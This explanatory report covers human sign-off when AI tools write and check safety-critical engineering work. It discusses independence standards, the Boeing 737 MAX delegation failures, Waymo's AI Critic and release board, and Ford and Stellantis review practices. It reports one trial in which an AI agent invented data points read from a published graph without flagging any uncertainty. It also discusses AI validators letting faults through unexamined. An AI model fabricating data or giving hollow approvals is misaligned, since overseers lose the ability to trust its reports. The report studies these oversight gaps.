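# Human sign-off when AI tools check the work of other AI tools in safety-critical engineering

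## How safety-critical engineering is checked and where AI now does the checking

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Steering software, flight controls and reactor protection systems all qualify, and the release of a highly capable AI model raises some of the same worries. Engineers in these fields assume that whoever makes something will make mistakes, so other people check the work at several stages. At the end, a named person or body gives the sign-off, a recorded decision to accept the work and let it proceed.

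AI tools now do some of the engineering work and some of the checking. A generator, an AI tool that produces engineering work such as code, tests, designs or safety documents, can write a steering routine in minutes. An AI validator, an AI tool that judges engineering work, can pass the routine a few minutes later. The person who signs off may then be accepting something that nobody has read. The danger depends largely on what people used to catch when they did read it.

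### Requirements, verification and validation

Engineers check a system against its requirements, which state what it must do or must never do. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, drew on projects at the American contractor TRW to argue that requirements should be testable. A requirement for "real-time response" to queries is not testable until it gives a time limit, such as two seconds. The phrase looks definite, but two engineers can read it differently and discover the disagreement only much later.

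Verification means checking that the work meets its requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system serve the real need safely. In 1984 Boehm summed up verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?", as reproduced in course slides from UC Irvine. The formal definition given with these questions is narrower. It describes validation as a final evaluation of the software against its requirements, so a wrong requirement could go undetected. Safety work needs the broader definition from the engineers' professional body IEEE (2004), whose standard also covers whether the software satisfies its intended use.

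Code can pass verification and still fail on the road because its requirement is wrong. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) note in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, that designers may cap the steering torque requested by a function that keeps a car in its lane, for instance at 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it by hand. The same cap may limit how sharp a bend the function can follow. Code that never requests more than 3 newton-metres passes verification. If the car then runs wide on a bend that needs 4, the code is correct but the requirement is wrong for that road. Such mistakes are not rare. In Boehm's data from TRW and IBM, now more than forty years old, requirements and design errors outnumbered coding errors on large projects.

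### One function, checked by people

Suppose a supplier starts to build this lane-keeping function. Becker and colleagues worked through the early stages for a generic system of the same kind, following ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Their numbers serve as the supplier's in this example.

Work begins with a hazard analysis, which identifies how the system could hurt someone. The analysts listed 24 things the system does, such as detecting the left lane marking or calculating the torque that returns the car to its path. They considered seven ways each function could fail: it is lost, does too much, does too little, works intermittently, acts in the wrong direction, acts when it shouldn't, or gets stuck. They identified 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard for the whole vehicle. A second method, which looks for commands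 that become unsafe in a particular context, revealed one situation that the first had not listed separately, in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. After discussing it, the analysts included it in a broader hazard about handing control back and forth. The final list had five hazards, including too little steering to stay in the lane, too much steering, and disengagement without warning.

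They then rated each hazard from A to D, with D the most severe, by combining how bad the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. A higher rating brings stricter demands on the development work that follows. The ratings depended heavily on a judgement about drivers. For a car that handles both steering and speed while the driver supervises, they rated too little steering B if the design keeps the driver engaged and D if it leaves room for the driver's attention to wander. Becker and colleagues say that the list of malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

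The five hazards led to five safety goals, and those goals led to 47 functional safety requirements. One requires the system to move to a safe state and notify the driver if the calculated torque exceeds the permitted limit. Another sets a deadline for calculating the steering correction but leaves the number of seconds "TBD" (to be determined). In a real project, someone has to choose that number and justify it.

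The NHTSA study stops at this conceptual stage, so the supplier does the later stages without its guidance. The program represents a pull to the right as a positive number and a pull to the left as a negative one. A developer coding the torque limit makes a plausible mistake and checks only whether the torque is greater than 3. Because minus 5 is not greater than 3, the code limits pulls to the right but not to the left.

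A tester working from the requirement, without looking at the code, tries an excessive torque in each direction, and the left-hand test fails. If the tester had forgotten the left, a colleague reviewing the code line by line could still have spotted the faulty comparison. Tests on the complete car give another chance to catch it. Becker and colleagues outline seven test scenarios with deliberately injected faults, such as swapped signals for the left and right lane markings. They describe these as a small fraction of what a full programme might need.

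A safety engineer then assembles the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the function is safe enough for its stated use. It links each hazard to the requirements that control it, and each requirement to tests and review records. An assessor who did not do the work reads the argument and looks for flaws. Standards set how independent of the developers the assessor must be. Finally, a release board signs off. The board is the human validation body here, meaning the person, board or outside assessor with authority to accept or refuse the work.

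### The same function, with AI in the middle

Now the supplier gives the 47 requirements to a generator, which writes the code and the tests. An AI validator reviews both. The people at the start and end of the process keep their roles.

| Stage | Who looked before | What happens now | Does a person still look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Safety engineers | Safety engineers do the analysis | Yes |
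| Requirements | The engineers who wrote them, and a reviewer | The same people do the same work | Yes |
| Code | The developer, while writing it | The generator writes it | No |
| Tests | The tester, while deciding what might go wrong | The generator writes and runs them | No, apart from the totals |
| Review | A colleague, reading the change | The AI validator gives a verdict | No |
| Safety case | The safety engineer and the assessor | The same people read test totals and the AI verdict | Yes, but at one remove |
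| Release | The board | The board reads the safety case | Yes, but at one remove |

Of the three lost inspections, only the colleague's review would have appeared in the project plan as a check. The other two are easy to overlook because they happened as part of other work. The developer had to think about torque to write the comparison, and the tester had to imagine the car pulling left to write the test.

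The left-hand fault can now reach sign-off undetected. The generator writes the same faulty comparison, along with tests that happen to use only positive torques, and the tests pass. The AI validator compares the code, tests and requirement and reports no discrepancy. The assessor sees a requirement with a passing test and a clean review, and the board signs. An AI validator might well catch a fault this simple, though experiments are needed to find out how often such tools do. If it doesn't, nobody looks at the code at any later stage in this version of the pipeline.

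The stretch from code to review is the oversight gap, meaning the part of a chain of checks that no competent person with the power to refuse has examined. The board has that power, but it doesn't close the gap because it examined only a summary. A trainee who reads the code but has no authority to stop it doesn't close the gap either, nor does a senior manager who opens the file without knowing how the program represents left and right. The code in the gap may be perfect, but the company has no human judgement of its own to rely on when it says so.

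Engineering has had oversight gaps before. Few people read the machine code that a compiler produces, and safety standards address this through tool qualification, the evidence a standard requires before engineers may rely on a tool's output without checking it further. An oversight gap therefore doesn't prove negligence, but it does mean that something other than a person reading the output has to provide the assurance.

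Real projects often leave less to the AI than the invented supplier does. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a pilot at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, where developers working on production code had an AI assistant that could generate and verify code. They used the verification tool more than any other, and ran it on their own existing code as well as on generated code. They did not fully trust its output, despite its good scores. Developers stayed involved and used the AI validator as a second opinion.

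*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) divides the work differently. In its system, FORGE, a language model writes Java code under set restrictions, and separate tools then use formal verification to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification, which an engineer still writes. The paper presents this as the division of labour that safety-critical software has followed for decades, and the comparison is fair for verification. But it also lists what certification would still require, including validation of the requirements, independence of the checkers, tool qualification and review of the assurance case, or safety case. The requirements need validation because a proof that the lane-keeping code respects a limit of 3 newton-metres does not show that the limit is right.

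### How common the arrangement is

The most direct figures are for software in general. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In total, 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe took part, and 325 finished the survey. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Fourteen per cent said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

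In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it joins the product, so the 47% is not the share of organisations with an oversight gap. On many teams, both an agent and a human must be reviewing the code. The value of the human review is harder to judge. Fifty-eight per cent said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. On the invented lane-keeping project, a reviewer who checked only those two things would have approved the faulty torque limit.

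Some 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This filters out false alarms but does not catch faults the tool missed, because those faults have no flag to check.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and a finding that human reviewers are overwhelmed suits its business. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without any human review. Other LeadDev research suggests more caution. In a separate 2026 report, LeadDev reported that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% a year earlier, and that 57% of organisations required human review of all AI-generated code. The 28% and the 47% do not contradict each other, because the questions differ, but neither is a precise measure of the industry.

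For safety-critical firms the evidence is thinner, and most of it concerns the use of AI rather than its role in review:

- RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software (the software built into devices), surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on such systems in critical infrastructure. Embedded Computing Design's *New RunSafe Security Report* gives the results: 80.5% use AI tools in development, and 83.5% have put AI-generated code into production. The second share is larger than the first, which suggests that respondents read the questions loosely or counted code from elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, the uses include testing and documentation as well as code.
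- In cars, Auto Connected Car News' *Software Defined Vehicles AI-Designed & Safety Standards Not Met & Rusty?* (2026) reports that 71% of manufacturers and suppliers use AI in product design. The figure comes from Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026), a software vendor's survey with 466 responses from late 2025.
- Black Duck, another vendor, surveyed more than 750 developers for a 2025 report on embedded software and found AI coding assistants in 89% of teams. A quarter of the organisations prohibited them, and three-quarters of that quarter admitted that developers used them anyway.

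None of these figures measures how often an AI tool in a safety-critical firm reviews what an AI tool wrote, and there appears to be no published counterpart to LeadDev's 47% for such firms. But the Black Duck result suggests that strict industries have not kept the problem out. It implies that nearly one organisation in five has AI-assisted code that its own rules forbid, and a reviewer there may not know that no colleague thought the code through.

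A company that lets AI tools check AI work has to decide who reviews what remains and what authority they have to reject it. It also has to decide whether an AI validator's verdict can ever be enough on its own, what evidence would justify that, and who is accountable for a fault that gets through. LeadDev asked respondents a version of the last question, about a change that one AI agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. Forty-eight per cent said the person who requested the change was accountable for how it behaves in production, and 14% said the person who approved it was.

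## Rules on who must check the work

Safety standards require the checker to be independent of the maker in judgement, management and finances, because people overlook their own mistakes and an employee may hesitate to fail work that the boss wants to ship. These concerns predate AI, so most of the standards' wording assumes that both the maker and the checker are people.

### Judgement, management and money

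An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The annex explains independence but doesn't itself impose duties. IEEE (2025) has since published a successor that covers systems and hardware as well as software, but researchers writing about AI still start from the three parts.

Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development. They should also form their own understanding of the problem, as the lane-keeping tester did by working from the requirement alone. IEEE applies the same idea to tools, saying that checkers should have their own for testing and analysis, although they may share compilers and expensive simulations with the developers. They must test any shared tool for faults that could hide errors in the software, unless it is an off-the-shelf product with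 a long history of use.

Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers does the checking. The checkers choose which parts to examine, how and when, and can report their findings without the developers' prior approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot cut funding for an inconvenient investigation.

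Few projects have all three kinds of independence in full. In what IEEE calls the classical arrangement, a separate organisation does the checking, and regulations generally require this where a software failure could cost lives. A company may instead use its own staff, preferably people who did not build the product. They know the system well, but they may share the developers' assumptions, feel pressure from colleagues and lose their budget when the project runs late. IEEE counts all three kinds of independence as compromised when a company uses its own staff.

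### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators, including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), use a document called DO-178C when they approve airborne software. It sets objectives that the developer must show it has met. For example, the developer must show that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a software failure could have. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the verification, and the records must show that someone else did it.

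| Software level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew less able to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
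| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The drop in required independence between levels B and C is larger than it looks, because all five independent objectives at level C, and both at level D, belong to quality assurance, which audits whether the team followed its own plans and standards. At those levels, whoever writes a piece of code may also verify it. At levels A and B, a different person must check that the code does what its detailed requirements specify, but that person may work in the same team and draw on the same budget.

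ISO 26262, the car standard, pays more attention to the reviewer's place in the organisation. Its letters run the other way, with D the most severe. ISO (2018) defines four grades of independence:

| Grade | Is the check compulsory? | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, but recommended | Someone other than the author |
| I1 | Yes | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Yes | Someone outside the team that did the work, with a different direct superior |
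| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

The review of the safety case needs grade I1 for hazards rated A or B, I2 for C and I3 for D. The functional safety assessment, a broader judgement of whether the product is safe, is only recommended at B but needs an I3 assessor at D. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every rating, which is sensible because the other duties depend on the ratings this analysis produces.

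The difference matters for the lane-keeping function, where the choice between B and D for too little steering depended on the driver's attention. If no other hazard was rated above B, that judgement would decide whether the supplier had to bring in an assessor from outside the department. An optimistic assumption about drivers' attention would therefore weaken both the engineering requirements and the scrutiny of the work.

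The grades apply to what ISO calls confirmation measures, which are reviews of key documents, an audit of the process and the final assessment. Source code is not on the list. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares the previous edition of the car standard with DO-254, the aviation document for electronic hardware, and also finds that the car standard requests independence only for confirmation measures. A supplier could therefore meet every grade in the table without any independent person reading the code. The assessor can prevent this, because ISO lets assessors decide how deeply to look and gives them access to the information they need. An assessor who doubts the AI validator's clean review can ask to see the code.

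### A nuclear laboratory's rule for AI-written code

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear energy research, maintains MOOSE, a framework for building physics simulations, under an internal quality plan. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* that the plan requires an independent human reviewer to verify software. They say that no AI agent can meet this requirement, even one assigned to look for flaws in the work. AI checks may improve a submission before the human reviewer sees it, but they only supplement the human review.

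The plan has to fit NQA-1, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality standard for nuclear facilities, which has roughly 150 software requirements. Bhave and colleagues matched nine practices for AI-assisted work to its clauses. The central clause requires someone other than the originator to verify the work, so the laboratory has to decide who originated code that an AI agent wrote. It treats the person directing the agent as the originator, however little of the code that person typed. The originator is responsible for the submission, and a second person decides whether to accept it.

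Most of the other practices create records or enforce record-keeping. Each change carries a note of how much the AI did and a link to a statement of the change's purpose, to meet the documentation clauses. Developers keep logs of their sessions with the agent alongside the code, and Bhave and colleagues match this practice to the clauses on verification and testing. A file of standing instructions for agents is under version control, like other project documents. Automatic checks reject any submission that lacks its records, and every contribution must pass the full test suite. This matching of practices to clauses is the laboratory's own reading of NQA-1, not a ruling from the body that wrote the standard.

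Bhave and colleagues tried the practices on TMAP8, a MOOSE-based program that models how tritium, a radioactive fuel, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. In the first of two trials, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 implemented a published model of tritium escaping from an irradiated ceramic. The agent carried over an ambiguity in the original paper and left out a term for tritium released as radiation damage heals, so the program overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing exposed the omission after automated checks alone had missed it. In the second trial, an agent using an OpenAI model had to read data points off a published graph. It invented some of them without flagging any uncertainty, so a person extracted the data by hand.

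Bhave and colleagues conclude that human review is an "epistemic necessity" because people can reason beyond the source document, but the trials don't establish that it is necessary. They used no AI review agents, so nobody knows whether one would have found the missing term, particularly if it had other papers to compare. They do show that a plausible error can pass a full set of automated tests in a well-run project.

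The rule also makes it harder for human reviewers to keep up if submissions arrive several times faster, because they cannot hand the verdict to a machine. In an informal comparison, a developer using the agent needed about six hours for a case, while a comparable one had previously taken an experienced contributor who knew more about the physics four to five days.

### Whether a second AI would count

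If the lane-keeping supplier wanted an AI validator to count as the independent checker, it could propose a second agent in the same workflow, a fresh session of the model that wrote the code, or a model from another vendor. None of these would qualify under the Idaho rule. IEEE's 2004 annex, DO-178C and ISO 26262 were written before such tools existed, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

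IEEE's wording requires personnel who were not involved in development. An AI agent is not personnel, so on a plain reading it does not meet this requirement, whichever model it uses. Independent people could still use the agent as a tool, subject to the rules on tools. A second agent or a fresh session built on the generator's model looks like a tool shared with the developers, so the checkers would have to test it for flaws that could hide errors in the work. Another vendor's model looks more like a separate tool. The supplier might claim the exemption for products with a long history of use, but that would be hard to defend for a model released a few months ago.

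DO-178C leaves more room for tools. Its definition of independence, reproduced in the bilingual text *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, first calls for verification by a person other than the developer, then adds, "A tool may be used to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity." The standard therefore does not rule out an AI validator for being a machine, but the supplier would have to show the equivalence as part of tool qualification.

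DO-178C also calls for different people to write the code and the tests based on detailed requirements. If the engineer directing the generator counts as the developer, as at Idaho, that engineer could not make the check independent by opening a new session and accepting its result. A colleague who ran the same model and assessed its findings might satisfy the wording. This definition of independence does not depend on which company made the model.

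Using models from two vendors raises a question similar to an older one, whether two dissimilar tools can replace one qualified tool. Pothon, in a paper published by the software tools company AdaCore, notes that DO-178C gives no guidance on the older question and that certification authorities may answer it differently. A supplier would be wise to get its authority's agreement before relying on two models.

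The vendor's own test results may not be enough either. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) concludes that, at the two most demanding qualification levels, a tool's developers should not write the test cases that check it in the setting where engineers will use it. The paper is informational and not binding.

Every grade of independence in ISO 26262 refers to a person, and a note defines independence as organisational. An AI agent has no direct superior and belongs to no department, so it seems sensible to judge its independence by looking at the people who chose it, set it up and can overrule it. If those people are the development team, buying the model from a different vendor does not change the reviewer's place in the organisation.

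ISO lets reviewers and assessors use assistants who are not fully independent, as long as the assistants did not create the work and the reviewer appraises their input. The assessor remains responsible for the result. The clause refers to human assistants, but it suggests a workable role for AI. The validator could do much of the reading, while an I3 reviewer examines its findings and makes the decision.

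*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts IEEE's three parts of independence for AI agents. Technical independence means the verifier must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may run on a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's automated workflow must not start, configure or stop the verifier. Independence of incentives replaces financial independence, so the verifier must have no objective that rewards it for passing the work. People still approve in advance what the evidence must show, and they decide whether to release the work.

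Sion and April tested the technical part on three small Python services with 46 deliberately inserted faults. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote tests that caught 85.1% of them on average. A fresh session of the same model caught 95.4%. It wrote one set of tests from the specification before seeing the code and added more afterwards. A verifier using GPT-5.5, from another vendor, followed the same procedure and also caught 85.1%.

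This supports separating the sessions, but it is weak evidence against using a second vendor. The study tested only one pair of models, so the difference may reflect how good each was at the task. The builder's programs were all correct and only its tests were incomplete, so the study could not show whether a fresh session would repeat a builder's misreading of a requirement, which is what a supplier worried about the left-hand torque fault needs to know.

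### The Boeing 737 MAX

A competent checker may still not be free to refuse approval. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

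US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing ran a unit whose members reviewed designs and made findings for the FAA. Boeing selected and paid them. In IEEE's terms, they could be technically independent of a particular design, but their managerial and financial independence was weak.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff doing delegated work. It still thought delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed sufficiently involved. In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers had not known of a change that made MCAS more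 powerful.

The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 was harsher, describing the Boeing employees who represented the FAA as having conflicting loyalties. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA, and an independent reviewer can do little about evidence that the manufacturer withholds.

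Boeing responded that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes, and had strengthened its safety organisation. The FAA said it would work with the committee on improvements and had already begun its own. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, had earlier defended delegation, telling senators in 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department also supported keeping the system, with reforms. Companies now make a similar argument for AI review, saying they cannot hire enough people to read everything their AI tools write.

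Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation without ending it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do delegated work on airliners, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings about critical new design features. But an expert panel required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's revised structure still left room for retaliation, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

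*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stronger separation for outside evaluators of AI products. A selection committee would assign the evaluator, and an independent fund would pay it at agreed milestones. The worked example is a tutoring tool for schools, but the proposal addresses the power Boeing had to choose and pay its checkers. An AI validator has no salary to lose, but the people who choose the model, set its threshold for reporting a fault and decide when to override it do. On the lane-keeping project, these people may all work for the manager whose deadline depends on a pass.

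## How companies organise human review of AI-assisted work

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses one AI system to evaluate another's driving, but a human board decides whether to release new software. Ford and Stellantis rely more on experienced engineers who question designs or test-drive prototypes. AI laboratories have started letting outside assessors work in their offices. These reviewers differ in what evidence they see and whether they can refuse a release.

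### Waymo's AI Critic

Waymo calls the software that drives its cars the Driver. A second AI system, the Critic, searches records of the Driver's work for bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic examines the millions of miles the cars travel each week and tens of billions more in simulation, so engineers can focus on the hardest cases. Without an AI validator, people could review only a small sample of that driving.

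The Driver and the Critic both come from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes adapting this model to drive, to simulate traffic and to criticise driving. The adapted models are too big to run in a car or to process hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them.

Suppose a car passes a cyclist too closely. The Critic flags the event, and Waymo generates better ways to pass and trains the Driver on them. Waymo then tests the retrained Driver in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Waymo also uses the Critic in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

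Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate Critic reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because models built from the same base may miss the same problems. The Critic is also used in training, so if it doesn't penalise close passes, training won't discourage the Driver from making them, and the same Critic will then approve the result. Waymo has some evidence from other sources, including feedback from riders and local communities. Each car also has a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, although that system uses AI too.

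### The people who approve a Waymo release

The Critic's approval is not enough to put new software on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), describes twelve criteria that the company applies before each release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the hardware, the driving and the operation of the service, and whether engineers have dealt with them |
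| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the Driver avoids crashes that other road users initiate, compared with a reference such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
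| Impeded progress | How often cars stop, slow down or get stranded where they shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the Driver obeys traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often staff still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
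| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff resolve the serious ones on time |
| Field safety | New risks that appear once the cars are in service |

Some criteria concern the company's process as well as the car's performance. The system safety criterion, for example, covers whether staff have finished the planned hazard analyses, so a release can't do well on it merely because nobody looked for hazards.

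Waymo fixes or reconfirms the target for each criterion before an evaluation begins. Otherwise, a team that had seen its score would be tempted to choose a target it had already met. Favarò and colleagues do not give the numerical targets, and other Waymo papers give only some of them, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the full set is.

Three groups take part in the release decision. Each evaluation method has a technical expert as its owner. The owner recommends the method's targets, oversees its use and writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets beforehand and later the release, and is accountable for the whole process.

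The Board relies on judgement rather than a formula, and no criterion outranks the others. A single failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted one already under way. This lets the Board use good sense when a release narrowly misses one target, but it also allows people to argue for commercial reasons that eleven good results outweigh a bad one. Because the Board has already approved the targets, it would at least know that it was making an exception.

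The Board can attach conditions to its approval. It can limit the weather in which the new software operates, slow its rollout across the fleet, cap the total mileage and allow fewer miles in some cities than in others. Staff then compare the cars' performance with the predictions behind the approval and can suspend all or part of the service. Waymo can do this because it operates the cars it approves. The lane-keeping supplier would have much less control once customers had bought the car, so more would depend on its original sign-off.

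Waymo's safety case documents the company's review methods and tests whether they are sound. Certified safety experts who had not developed or run those methods led the writing. The methods' owners checked the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looked for bias. Favarò and colleagues say that separate writers are better placed to find flaws in the argument and less prone to confirming what they already believe. They don't explain whom these writers report to, which would help determine whether the arrangement meets the strictest grade of independence in ISO 26262.

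The Safety Board works largely from reports, so it sees much of the evidence secondhand, like the release board in the lane-keeping example. Waymo partly makes up for this by giving senior leaders direct access to the technical experts. For some criteria, the review also includes individual events, such as a sample of possible traffic violations or notable encounters with pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues don't explain how much the Critic influences the choice of events. If it has a large influence, people will mostly study driving that the Critic had already flagged as suspicious.

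### Ford's veteran engineers

After Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in a June 2026 survey of new-car quality by the research firm JD Power, its executives discussed an earlier mistake. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had wrongly assumed that giving AI the design requirements would produce a high-quality product.

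The press presented Ford's experience as an AI failure. Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* reported that experienced employees left before anyone had transferred their knowledge to the AI tools, and that quality suffered. Ford then hired, promoted or brought back more than 350 engineers to retrain the tools and improve their data collection. But Poon said the AI was not fundamentally broken and instead lacked the knowledge of the people who had left, The Next Web (2026) reported.

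Poon's explanation suggests that validation can miss dangers that were never written into the requirements. An engineer who has watched a seal fail in three successive models may know of such a danger. An AI tool working only from the requirements could check a new seal against them correctly and still approve a bad one. Retraining the tool would help only if someone could still explain what was missing.

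Ford's own account (2026) doesn't blame AI and describes a much broader reorganisation. In 2023, the company brought vehicle engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality staff into one organisation. Over the past few years, it has replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It also involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Ford reports in this account that it hired roughly 300 veteran engineers, but a company statement quoted in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a number above 350.

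Ford uses engineers with no daily production duties, whom it calls internal auditors, to run mandatory weekly design reviews and find possible failures before a design reaches the factory. Being outside the production schedule protects them somewhat from deadline pressure, though they still work for Ford. In its account, Ford doesn't say whether they can block a design. A mandatory review requires a design team to answer questions, but someone else may still be able to overrule the reviewer.

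Carscoops reports that Ford checks its software with a 40-person quality assurance team and more than 100,000 AI-powered tests. Poon said the company can rerun all the tests when engineers change the software late in development. Forty people could hardly study every result each time, so they probably do more good by choosing what to test and investigating failures. They could easily miss a badly designed test that passes.

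Ford has also expanded AI inspection in its factories, installing over 1,000 cameras across 33 plants. The cameras check details such as hose and electrical connections, and the system alerts an operator, who can correct a fault before the part moves down the line. Ford told Rogelberg that its quality gains depended on both AI and deep technical expertise.

The survey can't show which of these changes helped most. Ford says it had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than a year earlier, the biggest improvement among mainstream brands. But JD Power (2026) found that quality improved across the industry in nine of ten categories. Infotainment problems increased industry-wide, yet Ford says it improved most in that category and credits better software. The veterans' design reviews are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

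The survey is also a poor guide to safety, because it covers only the first three months of ownership and counts annoyances such as connectivity trouble. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States when the results came out. Galhotra described recalls as a lagging indicator and expected them to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones, but he couldn't say when.

### A Stellantis manager who drives every build

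Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Jeep and Chrysler, has a more personal form of review. In *The best thing that you can do for your career*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes riding in a prototype with Joydip Saha, the manager responsible for the company's hands-free driving system, which a human driver must supervise. Saha said his team had built the system in six weeks with the help of AI tools, and that a similar project used to take a year to 18 months.

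Saha forbids his engineers to use AI to design the system's architecture (its overall structure). He fears they would forget how to find and fix faults, and he expects engineers in a safety-critical business to be able to answer every question about their work. The rule ensures that the team still has people who understand how the parts fit together and can check AI-written code competently, though following the rule doesn't itself involve checking any particular piece of code.

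He also test-drives every new software build, sometimes twice a week. The prototype has a switch that cuts power to the driving system and returns control to the driver. During Lichtenberg's visit, the car headed for the wrong exit in a complicated parking garage, and Saha had to put his hands on the wheel. On suburban roads, the car responded smoothly when two other drivers made illegal lane changes at an intersection.

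A test drive can reveal problems that checking against written requirements would miss, such as a legal manoeuvre that frightens the passenger. It is much less useful for finding rare faults. If a build had no limit on leftward torque, Saha would notice only if the software happened to request too much of it while he was driving.

Saha considers any problem a customer faces to be his responsibility, so it is clear who is accountable for a bad build. But ISO 26262 would not treat him as an independent assessor, because he runs the project he is reviewing. The six weeks is also his own figure for building the system and does not include approving it for sale. Stellantis wants to cut vehicle development from four years to 24 months, starting with two models in 2027. Nearly everyone who told Lichtenberg about faster work also described checking the AI's output, and that checking will have to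 fit into the shorter schedule.

### Why AI laboratories need review before release

An AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, so a review just before release may come too late. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the testers assessed abilities such as planning laboratory work, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. Their work supplements OpenAI's own evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

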